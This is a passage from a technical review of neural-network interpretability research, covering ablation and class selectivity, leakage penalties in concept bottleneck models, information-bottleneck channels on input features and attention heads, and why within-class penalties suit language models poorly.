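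Before researchers could control selectivity in training, they studied it by ablation, which means setting a unit's output to zero in a trained network and measuring how much performance drops. Morcos and colleagues found that selective units were no more important than others. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the drop from removing it was −0.428 in their CIFAR-10 networks, so more selective units tended to matter less, and 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits. They got similar results when they used mutual information instead of the selectivity index.

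They also found that removing units harmed networks that had memorised random labels more than networks that had learned the true labels. Batch normalisation made networks less dependent on single units. It lowered the units' selectivity but raised the mutual information between each unit and the class. The frog detector and the leg detector differ in the same way, since a unit can give more information about the class while favouring no class in particular.

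Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, agreed about overall accuracy but reached a different conclusion because they also measured accuracy on each class. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Overall accuracy can hide such losses because a 23-point drop in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

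For more than half of the units in the fifth layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Removing the five most important units for a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, while removing random units made almost no difference. A unit's class selectivity predicted the largest drop in accuracy on any one class from removing it, but not the drop in overall accuracy. The unit's overlap with a labelled concept predicted the largest single-class drop less well, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that concept units contribute to many classes. For example, removing a wheel unit lowered accuracy most on classes in which wheels are an important part.

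*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some for specific classes, and some for none.

Leavitt and Morcos object that ablating a unit tests a network that has already learned to rely on it, so the result cannot show whether the network needed to learn such a unit at all. Also, if ten units carry the same information, removing any one of them does no harm, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the information is unimportant.

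Their objection is sound, but training a network without selective units tests whether image classifiers need such units. A person inspecting a particular network wants to know whether that network uses them, which ablation can show. A network trained without a bed detector may recognise bedrooms by other means, but the bed detector is still part of the correct explanation of Zhou and colleagues' network.

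### Blurred and adversarial images

In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos tested the same kinds of networks on distorted images. Lowering selectivity (α = −2) raised ResNet18's accuracy from 13.5% to 17% on copies of Tiny ImageNet with blur, noise and other everyday distortions. ResNet18 improved on all 15 types of distortion, and ResNet50 improved on 14. The advantage remained after they accounted for the networks' different accuracies on clean images.

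A classifier should ignore blur and noise, just as it should ignore the variations in lighting and background that within-class penalties aim to remove. Among these networks, those that ignored blur and noise better had units that were *less* class-selective.

Adversarial images, which contain tiny changes calculated from the network's own gradients to make it misclassify them, gave the opposite result. Networks with low selectivity were easier to fool, and the gap grew with the size of the changes. Leavitt and Morcos found that activity in the early layers of these networks varied in more independent directions and that their units responded more evenly to small changes in the image. They conclude that this gives an attacker more to exploit.

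Training for robustness also changed class selectivity. Training on adversarial images raised it, while training with AugMix, which improves robustness to distorted images, lowered it. Class selectivity therefore improves accuracy on adversarial images but reduces it on clean and distorted ones, so the title of the original paper, *Selectivity considered harmful*, does not hold for adversarial images.

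### Selectivity in the first pass through the data

It is unclear why networks learn class-selective units if they do not need them. To investigate this, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, trained ResNet-50 networks on the full ImageNet data set and measured selectivity after every pass through the data. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass in all four blocks of layers. Over the next few passes, it fell and then settled in the first three blocks but stayed high in the last.

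They then lowered selectivity in the first three blocks with a strong term (α = −20). With the term on from the start, the network became much less accurate and never caught up while the term stayed on. Adding it only after one to five passes left accuracy nearly the same as without it. When they turned the term off after the first four passes, the network recovered by about the 20th. Raising selectivity early in training also hurt accuracy, so the network seems to learn roughly the right amount of selectivity by itself.

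Ranadive and colleagues suggest that, because the first and last layers compute very similar things early in training, class-selective units in early layers may serve as a crude shortcut to the answer, which the network later replaces. They found that this similarity was high in the first few passes and low afterwards. But they did not test whether it causes the selectivity, and they present the explanation as speculation.

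The batch size may be a weakness. They trained their standard networks with 256 images per batch, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes. If they used similar batches for the networks with the added term, most classes had no image in a given batch, and the class that activated a unit most was often represented by a single image. Leavitt and Morcos had already described handling large numbers of classes as an open problem for their method. However, the term did lower selectivity on the 50,000 validation images, so it worked at least roughly as intended.

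The result matters for other penalties on hidden units, because a penalty's effects may depend on when it begins. Blot and colleagues, for example, added SHADE to their ImageNet network only after ordinary training, so their result provides little evidence about how the penalty would affect a network trained with it from the start.

### Is a class-tuned unit easier to understand?

Meta AI (2020), the company laboratory where Leavitt and Morcos worked, equated class-selective units with "easy-to-interpret neurons" when it announced the results, and wrote that such neurons can impair a network. The experiments support this only if class-selective units are easy to interpret, which Leavitt and Morcos did not test. They did not show the units to participants or compare them with labelled concepts.

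Leavitt and Morcos had themselves set a stricter standard in a position paper of the same year, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). They argued that researchers rely too much on intuition, that interpretability claims must be open to disproof, and that methods meant to help people need controlled experiments with people. They also suggested that class selectivity may be a "red herring". If a network can recognise cats without cat units, finding a cat unit in another network may reveal little about how networks recognise cats. They recommended studying patterns of activity across many units instead.

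However, a unit can have a clear meaning without being selective for a class. In the car-and-boat example, a unit for red paint has a selectivity of zero but is easy to understand. The leg detector and the bed unit are also easy to name, and neither belongs to a single class. Morcos and colleagues noted in 2018 that they had not examined selectivity for features other than classes. Leavitt and Morcos cite work by Ukita in which networks with more units tuned to edge orientation generalised better, and removing such units did more damage than removing others. Lowering class selectivity might therefore leave a network with more detectors of shared parts, which could make it easier to understand.

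It might also leave a network with more polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things. The index can't distinguish the two cases. With ten classes, a unit that is on only for cars and trucks because both have wheels scores 0.8, and so does a unit that is on only for frogs and ships for no common reason. The two units also have the same within-class entropy and the same information about the class. A network with low average selectivity could therefore be full of interpretable units or full of arbitrary mixtures.

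Class names are a poor guide to whether a unit is polysemantic or detects one feature shared by several classes. Zhou and colleagues describe a unit whose removal most hurt the classification of ambulances, tow trucks and bottles of fizzy drink. From the class names alone, it looks polysemantic, but the images that activate it most show signs on a white background, a single visible pattern. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the images, and probably at the units in the layer below, as *DUNE* does when it splits mixed units. Splitting a unit also shows that higher selectivity need not reduce accuracy if the network can have more units, because the new units together compute exactly what the old one did. Leavitt and Morcos held the number of units fixed, so they measured the accuracy lost to class-tuned units in a network that could not grow.

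One piece of evidence supports the link between class selectivity and readability. Batch normalisation lowered class selectivity in the networks of Morcos and colleagues and the number of concept detectors in those of Bau and colleagues. The two groups used different networks and data, so the agreement may be a coincidence. A direct test would apply concept matching, or a prediction test with human participants, to networks trained with several values of α.

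*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that methods that intervene on a network are better at producing claims that evidence can disprove than methods that only describe it. But an intervention supports a claim only if the unit keeps the same role, the effects are predictable, and researchers decide in advance what would count as failure. Current methods often don't meet these conditions.

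Such a test is possible for single units. A person could look at the images that activate a unit, predict which classes the network will recognize less accurately when the unit is removed, and then check the prediction. For the bed unit, most people would probably name bedrooms, and some would think of youth hostels. Part detectors as well as class detectors could score well on this test, and it could show whether people understand networks with raised selectivity, or networks trained with a within-class penalty, better than ordinary ones.

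## Experiments with penalties on layers of named concepts

A class-selectivity term ties a unit to a class but does not specify what the unit detects. In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts first, and training assigns one to each unit. A unit may still carry information beyond its concept, which two recent information-bottleneck penalties aim to remove.

### Concept bottleneck models and corrections

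Training a concept bottleneck model takes images with two kinds of label, the class and the value of every concept. Most experiments use CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the wings are red. The loss is

loss = classification error + λ × Σ error in predicting concept C_i from unit Z_i

where λ sets the weight of the concepts. The layers that predict the class receive only the concept layer Z.

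This restriction lets people change the predicted class by correcting a concept. Koh and colleagues contrast it with a network that predicts the concepts as a side output and the class from some other layer, where overwriting a predicted concept would not change the predicted class. In bottleneck models for bird photographs and knee X-rays, correcting wrong concepts at test time substantially improved accuracy.

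Designers choose what values the later layers receive and how to train the model. In a soft model, the later layers receive a continuous value for each concept, such as 0.93, while in a hard model they receive only 0 or 1. Joint training minimises the concept error and the classification error together, so the classification error can change the concept units. Independent training fits the concept layer to the concept labels alone and trains the later layers to predict the class from the true concept labels.

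To correct a concept in a soft model, researchers usually set its unit to the 95th percentile of the unit's values in the data if the concept is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent. They can't set the concept's probability to exactly 1, because a sigmoid function computes the probability from the unit's value, which would have to be infinite. Almudévar and colleagues object that this correction also overwrites any leaked information in the unit.

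### Scores for leakage

Researchers measure concept leakage in several ways. One score compares a unit with its own label. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, a comparison of concept models, use

label leakage = max(0, I(Z_i;Y) − I(C_i;Y)) / H(Y)

averaged over the concepts. Take the eight images of cars and boats, where colour says nothing about the vehicle, so I(C_i;Y) is zero. If a unit for red paint outputs 0.95 for red cars, 0.90 for red boats, 0.10 for blue cars and 0.05 for blue boats, it identifies the vehicle exactly, and its leakage is 1, the maximum. Rounding the values to 0 and 1 brings the leakage down to 0, which explains the appeal of hard models.

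The oracle impurity score also counts information about other concepts. For every pair of a unit and a concept, it measures how well the unit predicts the concept, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a random image with the concept ranks above a random image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score compares this table with the one the true labels would give:

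impurity = 2 × (root of the summed squared differences) / number of concepts

If two concepts, such as red paint and light background, are unrelated, the true labels of one predict the other with an AUC of 0.5. If the unit for red paint predicts the background with an AUC of 0.75 and all other AUCs match those from the true labels, the impurity is 2 × 0.25 / 2 = 0.25. The results below are impurities multiplied by 100.

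Almudévar and colleagues instead leave some known attributes out of the concept list. They train one classifier to predict an omitted attribute from the concept labels, and another to predict it from the labels plus Z. They measure leakage as the drop in uncertainty from the first classifier to the second, as a share of the attribute's entropy. The impurity score largely agrees with this more direct test. Across the models they compared, the rank correlation between the two was between 0.66 and 0.90 on five data sets.

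*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as how much a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible prediction from the true concepts. This measure detects information spread thinly over many units, which a score for single units can miss.

A model can have a low label leakage score without using its concepts to predict the class. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.002 for an energy-based one. The energy-based model's score is near zero because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts.

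### Limiting each unit to its own concept

The penalty in Minimal Concept Bottleneck Models, by Almudévar and colleagues, acts on

Σ I(X;Z_i|C_i)

This is the information each unit contains about the image beyond its own concept. It has the same form as the within-class information in the theory section, with a concept replacing the class and a single unit replacing the layer.

To compute it, they add noise of variance 1 to every unit and give each concept value a fixed reference, a bell curve centred at 3 if the concept is present and at −3 if it is absent. The penalty is the KL divergence from the unit's distribution to that reference, which reduces to half a squared distance:

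loss = classification error + λ × concept error + β × Σ ½ (m_i − t_i)²

Here m_i is the unit's value before the noise and t_i is the target, 3 or −3. Suppose the red unit outputs 2.6 for a red car on a light background and 3.4 for one on a dark background. Each image then has a penalty of 0.08. The penalty is zero when both values are 3, so the unit's value no longer differs between the two backgrounds. A correction sets the unit to 3 or −3, the values the network already uses.

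Unlike the class-conditional penalties, this penalty also favours readable units over rotated blends of concepts, because a unit that blended "red" and "light background" would match neither concept's target.

The table shows what a strong penalty did in five data sets. MPI3D and Shapes3D are images of simple objects, for which the class is the object's shape. All values are in %:

| Data set | Leaked, ordinary | Leaked, strong penalty | Class accuracy, ordinary | Class accuracy, strong penalty |
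|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (50 animal species) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence that the penalty works as intended. Almudévar and colleagues arranged these data so that the concepts alone could not determine the shape. In MPI3D, for example, the network also needed the object's horizontal position, which was not a concept. The ordinary model reached 99.9% accuracy only because its concept units also encoded that position. Under the strong penalty, accuracy fell to 24.9%, close to the 24.2% of a hard model that passes on only binary concepts. The penalty also removed information that was irrelevant to the class. The ordinary model kept 7.4% of the information about vertical position, while the penalised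 model kept none, even at the weakest setting.

Very little leakage can be enough for high accuracy. On Shapes3D, leakage was 2.5% under a weak penalty, and the network still classified every image correctly.

On photographs the effect is much smaller. Leakage on CIFAR-10 fell by less than one point, and the drop on CUB from 3.8% to 2.4% is about the size of the variation between runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing leakage completely is hard for varied images. Concept accuracy on CUB stayed close to that of the ordinary model, at 95.8% against 96.3%.

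The experiments also simulated corrections, starting with the concepts the network was least sure of. Correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error of ordinary models, as expected from leakage. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, the minimal models with weak and medium penalties benefited most, especially when only some of the concepts were corrected. On AwA2, where every model leaked little, the methods performed almost identically.

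### Penalising information between input and concepts

Galliamov and colleagues penalise the concept layer as a whole. Writing E for the layer below the concept layer, their objective is to maximise

I(E;Z) + I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)

This is the information bottleneck objective with an added term that links the concept layer to the layer below it. No human-named concept appears in the formula. The names enter when Galliamov and colleagues replace I(E;Z) with something computable, the error in predicting the concept labels. One version of the loss is then

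loss = classification error + concept error + β I(X;Z)

and they estimate I(X;Z) by comparing how probable a concept layer's values are for one image with how probable they are over a random batch. This requires a noisy layer, so they add two small components that set a mean and a noise level for each concept. The other version has no explicit term for the input:

loss = classification error + (1 − β) × (concept error − entropy of the concept layer)

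Their estimate of that entropy adds up the logarithms of the noise levels, so in practice this version rewards noisier units.

Total information seems a blunt target, since it includes what the units should hold. But the chain rule splits it, with C now standing for all the concepts together:

I(X;Z) = I(Z;C) + I(X;Z|C)

If the concept error equals H(C|Z), its ideal value, then the concept error plus β I(X;Z) equals (1 − β) H(C|Z) + β I(X;Z|C), up to a constant. At the chosen β of 0.5, the loss penalises leakage, I(X;Z|C), and halves the weight on predicting the concepts. Unlike the minimal models' penalty, the I(X;Z) penalty does not depend on which unit holds which information, so only the concept error ties units to named concepts.

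Galliamov and colleagues added both versions to several existing designs. The table shows results on CUB for the entropy version, and results for the other version were similar. ProbCBM predicts a distribution for each concept, IntCEM represents each concept as a list of numbers and is trained with simulated corrections, and AR-CBM predicts the concepts one after another.

| Model | Impurity, ordinary | Impurity, penalised | Class accuracy, ordinary (%) | Class accuracy, penalised (%) |
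|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint | 4.69 ± 0.43 | 2.01 ± 0.07 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| Hard, joint | 4.31 ± 0.57 | 2.59 ± 0.65 | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| Hard, independent | 3.77 ± 0.58 | 3.58 ± 0.76 | 64.4 | 68.9 |
| ProbCBM | 4.30 ± 0.10 | 2.43 ± 0.38 | 71.8 | 74.1 |
| IntCEM | 8.74 ± 0.30 | 6.15 ± 0.20 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| AR-CBM | 3.90 ± 0.27 | 2.84 ± 0.26 | 76.1 | 77.7 |

Impurity more than halved in the soft joint model, where the classification error can push the most extra information into the units. In the hard independent model, the change was well within the variation between runs. This is plausible because independent training doesn't optimize the concept units for predicting the class.

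The accuracy gains do not follow the same pattern. The hard independent model gained the most, 4.5 points, with almost no change in impurity, and the hard joint model gained 0.4 points with a large drop in impurity. Cleaner units therefore probably do not explain the gains. The results for the hard models also need some caution, because an appendix states that all the models passed soft concept values to the classifier.

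Training for longer improved accuracy more than the penalty did. After 1,000 passes through the data instead of 100, the ordinary soft joint model reached 79.5%, and the penalised versions reached 80.6% and 81.0%. An ordinary network without a concept layer reached 91.9% on CUB.

On AwA2, accuracy changed little and fell in several designs, for example from 83.6% to 82.3% in the hard independent model. On aPY, a set of photographs in 32 classes, the soft joint model's accuracy rose by 5.3 points with one version and 6.3 with the other.

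The leakage results outside CUB are hard to trust. The AwA2 baselines for ProbCBM and AR-CBM match the CUB baselines in every digit, and every aPY average is within 0.1 of the AwA2 figure, although the two datasets have different images and concepts.

Removing concepts from the list raised the impurity far more than the penalty lowered it. When Galliamov and colleagues dropped the half of the concepts most informative about the species, the impurity of the ordinary soft joint model rose from 4.69 to 16.29, and that of the penalised model reached 13.26.

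### Corrections with good and bad concepts

To simulate corrections, Galliamov and colleagues replaced the models' predictions for randomly chosen groups of related concepts with the true labels. The penalised models became more accurate with each corrected group. The accuracy of ordinary soft joint models dipped midway, while hard models started with lower accuracy and improved slowly until most concepts were correct.

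They then replaced some of the 112 concepts with random ones, trained the soft joint models on the result, and averaged the accuracy over the number of corrected groups:

| Random concepts | Ordinary | Entropy version | Version with I(X;Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.4 | 65.6 | 64.6 |
| 4 | 53.1 | 64.5 | 63.4 |
| 8 | 51.3 | 53.1 | 60.1 |
| 16 | 50.7 | 60.2 | 59.4 |
| 32 | 46.1 | 52.9 | 51.2 |
| 64 | 32.1 | 30.5 | 29.3 |

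The advantage is about 11 points with clean concepts and 5 to 7 points when 32 of the concepts are random. When 64 are random, more than half the list, the penalised models are slightly worse. Galliamov and colleagues consider this sensitivity to bad concepts useful because it could help someone choose between two lists. But it is also a limit, because the penalty protects every labelled concept, whether useful or random.

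The table has no error bars, and the entropy version's dip at 8 random concepts suggests considerable noise. The averages also conflict with the earlier results. A penalised model whose accuracy starts at 72.7% and rises with every correction can't average 65.6%, so the corruption test probably used differently trained models.

### More compression, more leakage

If the penalty works by compression, a penalised concept layer should hold less information about the input than an unpenalised one. Galliamov and colleagues checked this using the information plane, which plots a layer's information about the input against its information about the label during training.

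For IntCEM, as expected, both versions reduced the information about the input, and the impurity fell. For AR-CBM, the curves were noisy, and the ordinary and penalised models ended with similar amounts of this information. Contrary to the prediction, the ordinary soft joint model compressed the input more than the penalised ones, both in the concept layer and in the layer below, yet it leaked more and classified less accurately.

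Their explanation is that ordinary models "over-compress", discarding features the task needs and producing noisy concepts. The penalised models, in their account, first become informative about the label and then drop only what is irrelevant. If a layer carries little information about the input, that can therefore be a sign that it has failed to learn.

The identity above shows that total information can rise while leakage falls, provided the information about the concepts, I(Z;C), rises by more than the total. But the concept accuracy of the soft joint model rose only from 95.6% to 96.1%, which is little sign of such a gain, and Galliamov and colleagues did not measure I(X;Z|C), which would settle the question. They also describe the penalised models as shedding noise through lower I(X;Z), which contradicts their own measurement for this design.

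So for the soft joint model, which had the largest relative drop in impurity, lower total information cannot explain the cleaner units. The penalty may still have removed leaked information specifically, but noise could also explain the result. Only the penalised models have noise in the concept layer, and noise by itself can hide the small differences in value that carry leaked information. Class accuracy on CUB stayed between 72.2% and 72.9% as β changed from 0.1 to 0.9, which is odd if the strength of the compression drives the gain. The paper does not include a model with the noise but without the penalty, which would separate the two explanations.

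The estimate of information in a soft layer without noise also depends on the estimation method, so comparing it with the estimate for a noisy layer may be misleading.

### An outside test, and a defence of leakage

Alshami and colleagues trained several kinds of concept model, including minimal models, on the same ResNet-50 architecture. They found almost no label leakage in hard models and more in soft ones. On CUB, the minimal model had the best class accuracy, 74%, but predicted only 72% of the concepts correctly, compared with 95% or 96% for the other models. High class accuracy with low concept accuracy is the reverse of the penalty's aim. Almudévar and colleagues had reported about 96% concept accuracy for their own minimal models, and the difference may come from a training problem.

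Their results on PartImageNet, which has photographs of 158 classes with 40 labelled parts, are more informative. A classifier trained on the true concepts reached about 12% accuracy, because the parts don't distinguish the classes. The hard models scored 9% or 10%, the minimal model 72% and the ordinary soft model 71%. By the surplus-accuracy definition, about 60 points of the minimal model's accuracy are leakage. Its penalty weight was 0.3, at most a tenth of the weights that removed all or most of the leakage in MPI3D. A stronger penalty might have removed the leakage here too, along with most of the accuracy.

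Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) disputes that removing leakage would be an improvement, arguing in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing "benign" leakage, which supplies the missing information but leaves each concept in a known place where a person can correct it. To encourage this, the training loss includes the classification error the model would make after someone had corrected every concept.

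With only 22 concepts on CUB, an independently trained model without this extra information reached 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 additional unnamed units and the new loss term reached 73.3%, predicted the concepts about as well, and improved more under corrections. Its classifier also used the concepts similarly. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species fell on the same concepts as in the non-leaky model, which is about the overlap between two non-leaky models.

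Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that common measures give no reason to call the leaky model less interpretable, which seems too strong. The non-leaky model is often wrong, but a person can follow its decision from start to finish because it depends on 22 named values. In the leaky model, 500 unnamed units account for much of the accuracy, and no one can say what they contribute. The argument does support putting the leftover information in separate units rather than inside named ones, as Almudévar and colleagues suggest for future work.

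### Where the names come from

In all these models, the meaning of a unit comes from the labels. The penalty makes a unit called "red wings" carry less information about everything else, but it does not find the concept or choose its name. The filter loss, by contrast, used no part labels, and people named its filters afterwards. For CIFAR-10, Almudévar and colleagues used no human annotations, but the names still came from outside the penalty. They took the concepts from the language model GPT-3 and used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to label which images had them.

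A clean unit is thus only as meaningful as its label. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) explains that every training image of a species in CUB has the same concept labels. A photograph in which a branch hides the wings still has the label for their colour. A network can therefore learn to recognise the species and output its list of concepts without looking at the wings. Setting units to the true labels in a simulated correction may then supply facts about the species that no one could see in the photograph.

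Alshami and colleagues tested for this with artificial bird images in which one attribute had been replaced by another. All the models, including the minimal one, detected the new attribute less often than chance. The researchers also measured how much of the evidence for a concept lay within the region people had outlined for it. On Pascal-Part, which has outlines of 89 object parts, the share was about 6% for both the ordinary and the minimal model. Neither penalty includes a term for the location of a unit's evidence in the image, so a unit can satisfy it with evidence from the wrong place, as long as that evidence predicts the label.

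## Experiments that limit information flow to make it visible

The mathematics behind the concept-layer penalties can also help to show where a network's evidence comes from, if the bottleneck is placed elsewhere in the network. Several recent experiments put a separate noisy channel on each source of information in a network and record how many bits pass through it. The aim is for a person to inspect this record, not to give single units a meaning.

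### One noisy channel per input feature

Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *The Distributed Information Bottleneck reveals the explanatory structure of complex systems*, borrowed the method from communications engineering, where several sources, such as video cameras, must compress their signals without seeing one another's. In their version, the sources are the features of a single input. A small network turns each feature X_i into a noisy message, and a second network, as complicated as the designer likes, predicts Y from all the messages together. If Z_i stands for the message about feature X_i (possibly several numbers, not a single unit), the loss is

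loss = β Σ I(X_i;Z_i) − I(Z;Y)

In practice, a KL penalty on each message replaces the first term of the objective, and the prediction error replaces the second. Murphy and Bassett start training with the channels almost fully open and raise β 100,000-fold within one run, until almost nothing gets through. Read in reverse, the run shows which distinctions the network transmits first when it can send only a little information.

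The channels have to sit before the features mix, as an example from Murphy and Bassett (2023), in *Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning*, makes clear. Let Y be the XOR of two independent on/off inputs, each on half the time. An ordinary bottleneck sees both inputs and can simply send the answer. Separate channels cannot, because neither input alone gives any information about Y:

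| What passes through | Bits about the inputs | Bits about Y |
|---|---|---|
| One shared channel: the XOR itself | 1 | 1 |
| Separate channels: X₁ only | 1 | 0 |
| Separate channels: both inputs, each wrong 11% of the time | 0.5 + 0.5 | 0.29 |
| Separate channels: both inputs, exact | 1 + 1 | 1 |

The shared channel uses the fewest bits, but it doesn't show how the answer depends on the two inputs. With separate channels, the way the bits are divided shows that both inputs matter equally, and only in combination. The third row also shows why noise is useful. A method that can only include or exclude whole inputs jumps from zero bits about Y to one, whereas noisy channels can provide any amount in between.

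A channel can also compress a single feature in more than one way. Four equally likely values a, b, c and d take 2 bits to tell apart. A 1-bit channel could merge a with b and c with d. It could instead send the true value half the time and the next value otherwise, with a following d, which also transmits 1 bit. The channel's output would then always distinguish a from c, but only sometimes a from b. For each feature, Murphy and Bassett draw a grid showing how easily the network can distinguish each pair of values.

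### Which distinctions come first

Murphy and Bassett's test case with a known answer is a circuit of logic gates with ten on/off inputs and one output. With a tight information budget, the network used only X₃, the input that passes through the fewest gates, and with a slightly larger one it used X₃ and X₁₀. Although X₁₀ feeds an XOR gate, it is informative by itself because the gate's other input is on more often than not. Murphy and Bassett also calculated how much information every possible subset of inputs carries about the output. A single training run had found most of the best subsets without this exhaustive search.

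On real data, the clearest example is a set of bicycle-rental records with 12 features for the date, time and weather. The bits in the table are KL values summed over all the features, so they are upper limits:

| Budget | What the network distinguished |
|---|---|
| 2 bits | commuting hours, the middle of the night and the rest of the day; roughly, hot from cold |
| 4 bits | also working days from days off, and the evening commute from the morning one |
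| 8 to 16 bits | nearly every hour, finer differences in temperature, and winter from the warmer seasons |

Four bits were enough to match models that add up a separate effect for each feature. When more bits were allowed, the root-mean-square error was 38.0, compared with 99.9 for one such additive model and 36.2 for the best unrestricted model tested. The bottleneck reduced accuracy slightly on this data set, though results on some of the others were only middling.

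However, the record covers only the input side. Murphy and Bassett write that they cannot say how the network used the distinctions, or that changing one input in a certain way would change the prediction. They also warn that the grids are easy to over-interpret, because people tend to imagine one bit as one yes-or-no question. In their study of simulated glass, the most useful single bit for predicting whether a spot was about to rearrange combined fractions of a bit from several density measurements. That bit gave 71.8% accuracy, and 20 bits gave 91.3%.

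The result also depends on the choice of input features. Murphy and Bassett trained a network to predict the colour at each point of the Mona Lisa from the point's height and horizontal distance. As the information budget shrank, the network kept using the height after it had stopped using the horizontal distance. When they instead described each position by its distance to four fixed points, they got a different series of approximations. The choice of axes is therefore a problem for the input as well as for the hidden layer. It is manageable for tables, whose columns already have names, but harder for photographs, which have no such columns.

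### Bottlenecks on attention

The channels can also go in a vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each one. Patches exchange information only through attention, in which several "heads" per layer gather values from other patches and add the result to each patch's stream.

Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, put a bottleneck on each head just before it writes to the stream. The head computes its update as usual. A small encoder turns the update into a noisy message, and a decoder turns the message back into an update. The loss is

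loss = classification error + β × Σ over heads and patches of the KL to a standard bell curve

A head incurs no penalty and communicates nothing if its message follows the same standard normal distribution for every patch. The network was small, with 12 layers of three heads each, or 36 channels in total. Unlike the rental study, this one used a fixed β for each network, and Murphy trained a new network for every budget.

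On 100 classes of ImageNet, accuracy was 69.2% without any attention and 78.2% for the ordinary network, so most of the performance requires no communication between patches. Allowing one nat of communication for every ten patches, about 20 nats per image, raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points, and allowing one nat per patch raised it by about 2 more. With β = 0, the modified network was still up to a point below the ordinary one, so the modification itself slightly lowers accuracy.

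A stronger penalty left fewer heads active, with all 36 active at β = 0.01, fourteen at β = 1, four at β = 4 and one at β = 10. The penalty makes the network readable in three ways. The KL values map where the network used its information budget across the patches. The patches' "votes" show how agreement develops. Without attention, the votes in one image were often spread over the equivalent of more than 50 classes, and they converged as communication increased. A person can also study the few active heads one at a time, since many of them sent only one or two meaningful numbers.

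The single head at β = 10 seemed to mark patches that belong to a repeated pattern. Murphy tested this by picking a random patch in each of 1,024 images and pasting copies of it elsewhere in the same image. The head's message shifted further as the number of copies rose from 4 to 16 to 64, while a head from the β = 4 network that seemed to do something else showed no such trend. All three networks trained at β = 10 from different starting weights had a repetition head. The copying test is better evidence than a gallery of strongly activating images because it changes the suspected cause without changing the patch. It shows that repetition drives the message, but not how the last steps of the network use the message to predict the class better.

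The networks become harder to interpret as their accuracy improves. Murphy found few strong matches between the four heads active at β = 4 and the fourteen active at β = 1, and describes a wide gap between the sparse networks and those close to ordinary accuracy. The steps that process each patch separately have no bottleneck, so they remain as hard to interpret as before.

Other researchers add the bottleneck after training. Information Bottleneck Attribution injects noise into a layer of a trained network and looks for the parts of an image that the noise can obscure without changing the prediction. This produces a heat map for that prediction and leaves the network's accuracy unchanged. Murphy objects that such methods probe a network under disturbances that were absent from its training, so its behaviour under noise may not reflect how it normally works. Training with the bottleneck avoids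 this problem because the network learns to work with the noise, but it also produces a different network. A retrained classifier with a single active head reveals little about one already in use, so training with the bottleneck is most useful to people who are willing to deploy the restricted network or who want to study how attention develops.

### Why language models need a different constraint

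A language model is also a classifier, in a sense, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), which plays the role of the class Y. A class-conditional penalty would pull together the hidden representations of all contexts that precede the same token.

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list how predicting the next token differs from classifying images. Their collection of simple children's stories has 29,233 different tokens, and large models use 50,000 to 128,000, far more than the number of units in a layer. Some tokens are very common and others rare, so most would be missing from any one batch. The worst problem for a within-class penalty is that the same text can continue in several ways. Over half of the sequences start with "Once upon a time", and three-quarters of those continue with a comma. The network computes one representation for that text,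 but the text belongs to more than one class. Suppose the remaining quarter all continued with the same other token, and the two class centres were a distance D apart. The best single representation would still have an average squared distance of 0.19 D² from the correct centre. The penalty could reach zero only if the two centres merged, which would erase the difference the network needs for its prediction.

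Measurements of real models fit this picture. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, split the variance of a late layer in 14 language models into parts. Variation among contexts with the same next token accounted for 79–91% of the total in every model but one, where it was 69%. Abrahao regards this variance as stored context and not as unfinished collapse. For a category of two tokens, say "he" and "she", Abrahao also proved a minimum spread:

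spread ≥ 16 q(1 − q) × I / R²

Here q is the average probability of "he" when the next token is one of the two, I is the information the context gives about which one it will be, and R limits the difference between the two tokens' output weights. If the context helps predict which token comes next, the representations have to differ. In all 286 pairs tested, the spread in the direction that separates the two tokens exceeded the bound's minimum, and the median was 21 times that minimum. The bound therefore explains why the variation can't be zero, but not why it is so large.

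Wu and Papyan found that within-class variation fell as they scaled up 230 small models. However, their measure divides variance by the fourth power of the distance between class means, so doubling all the activations would by itself cut the measured value to a quarter. Abrahao used the same kind of measure in an earlier draft but dropped it after it produced a false trend with model size.

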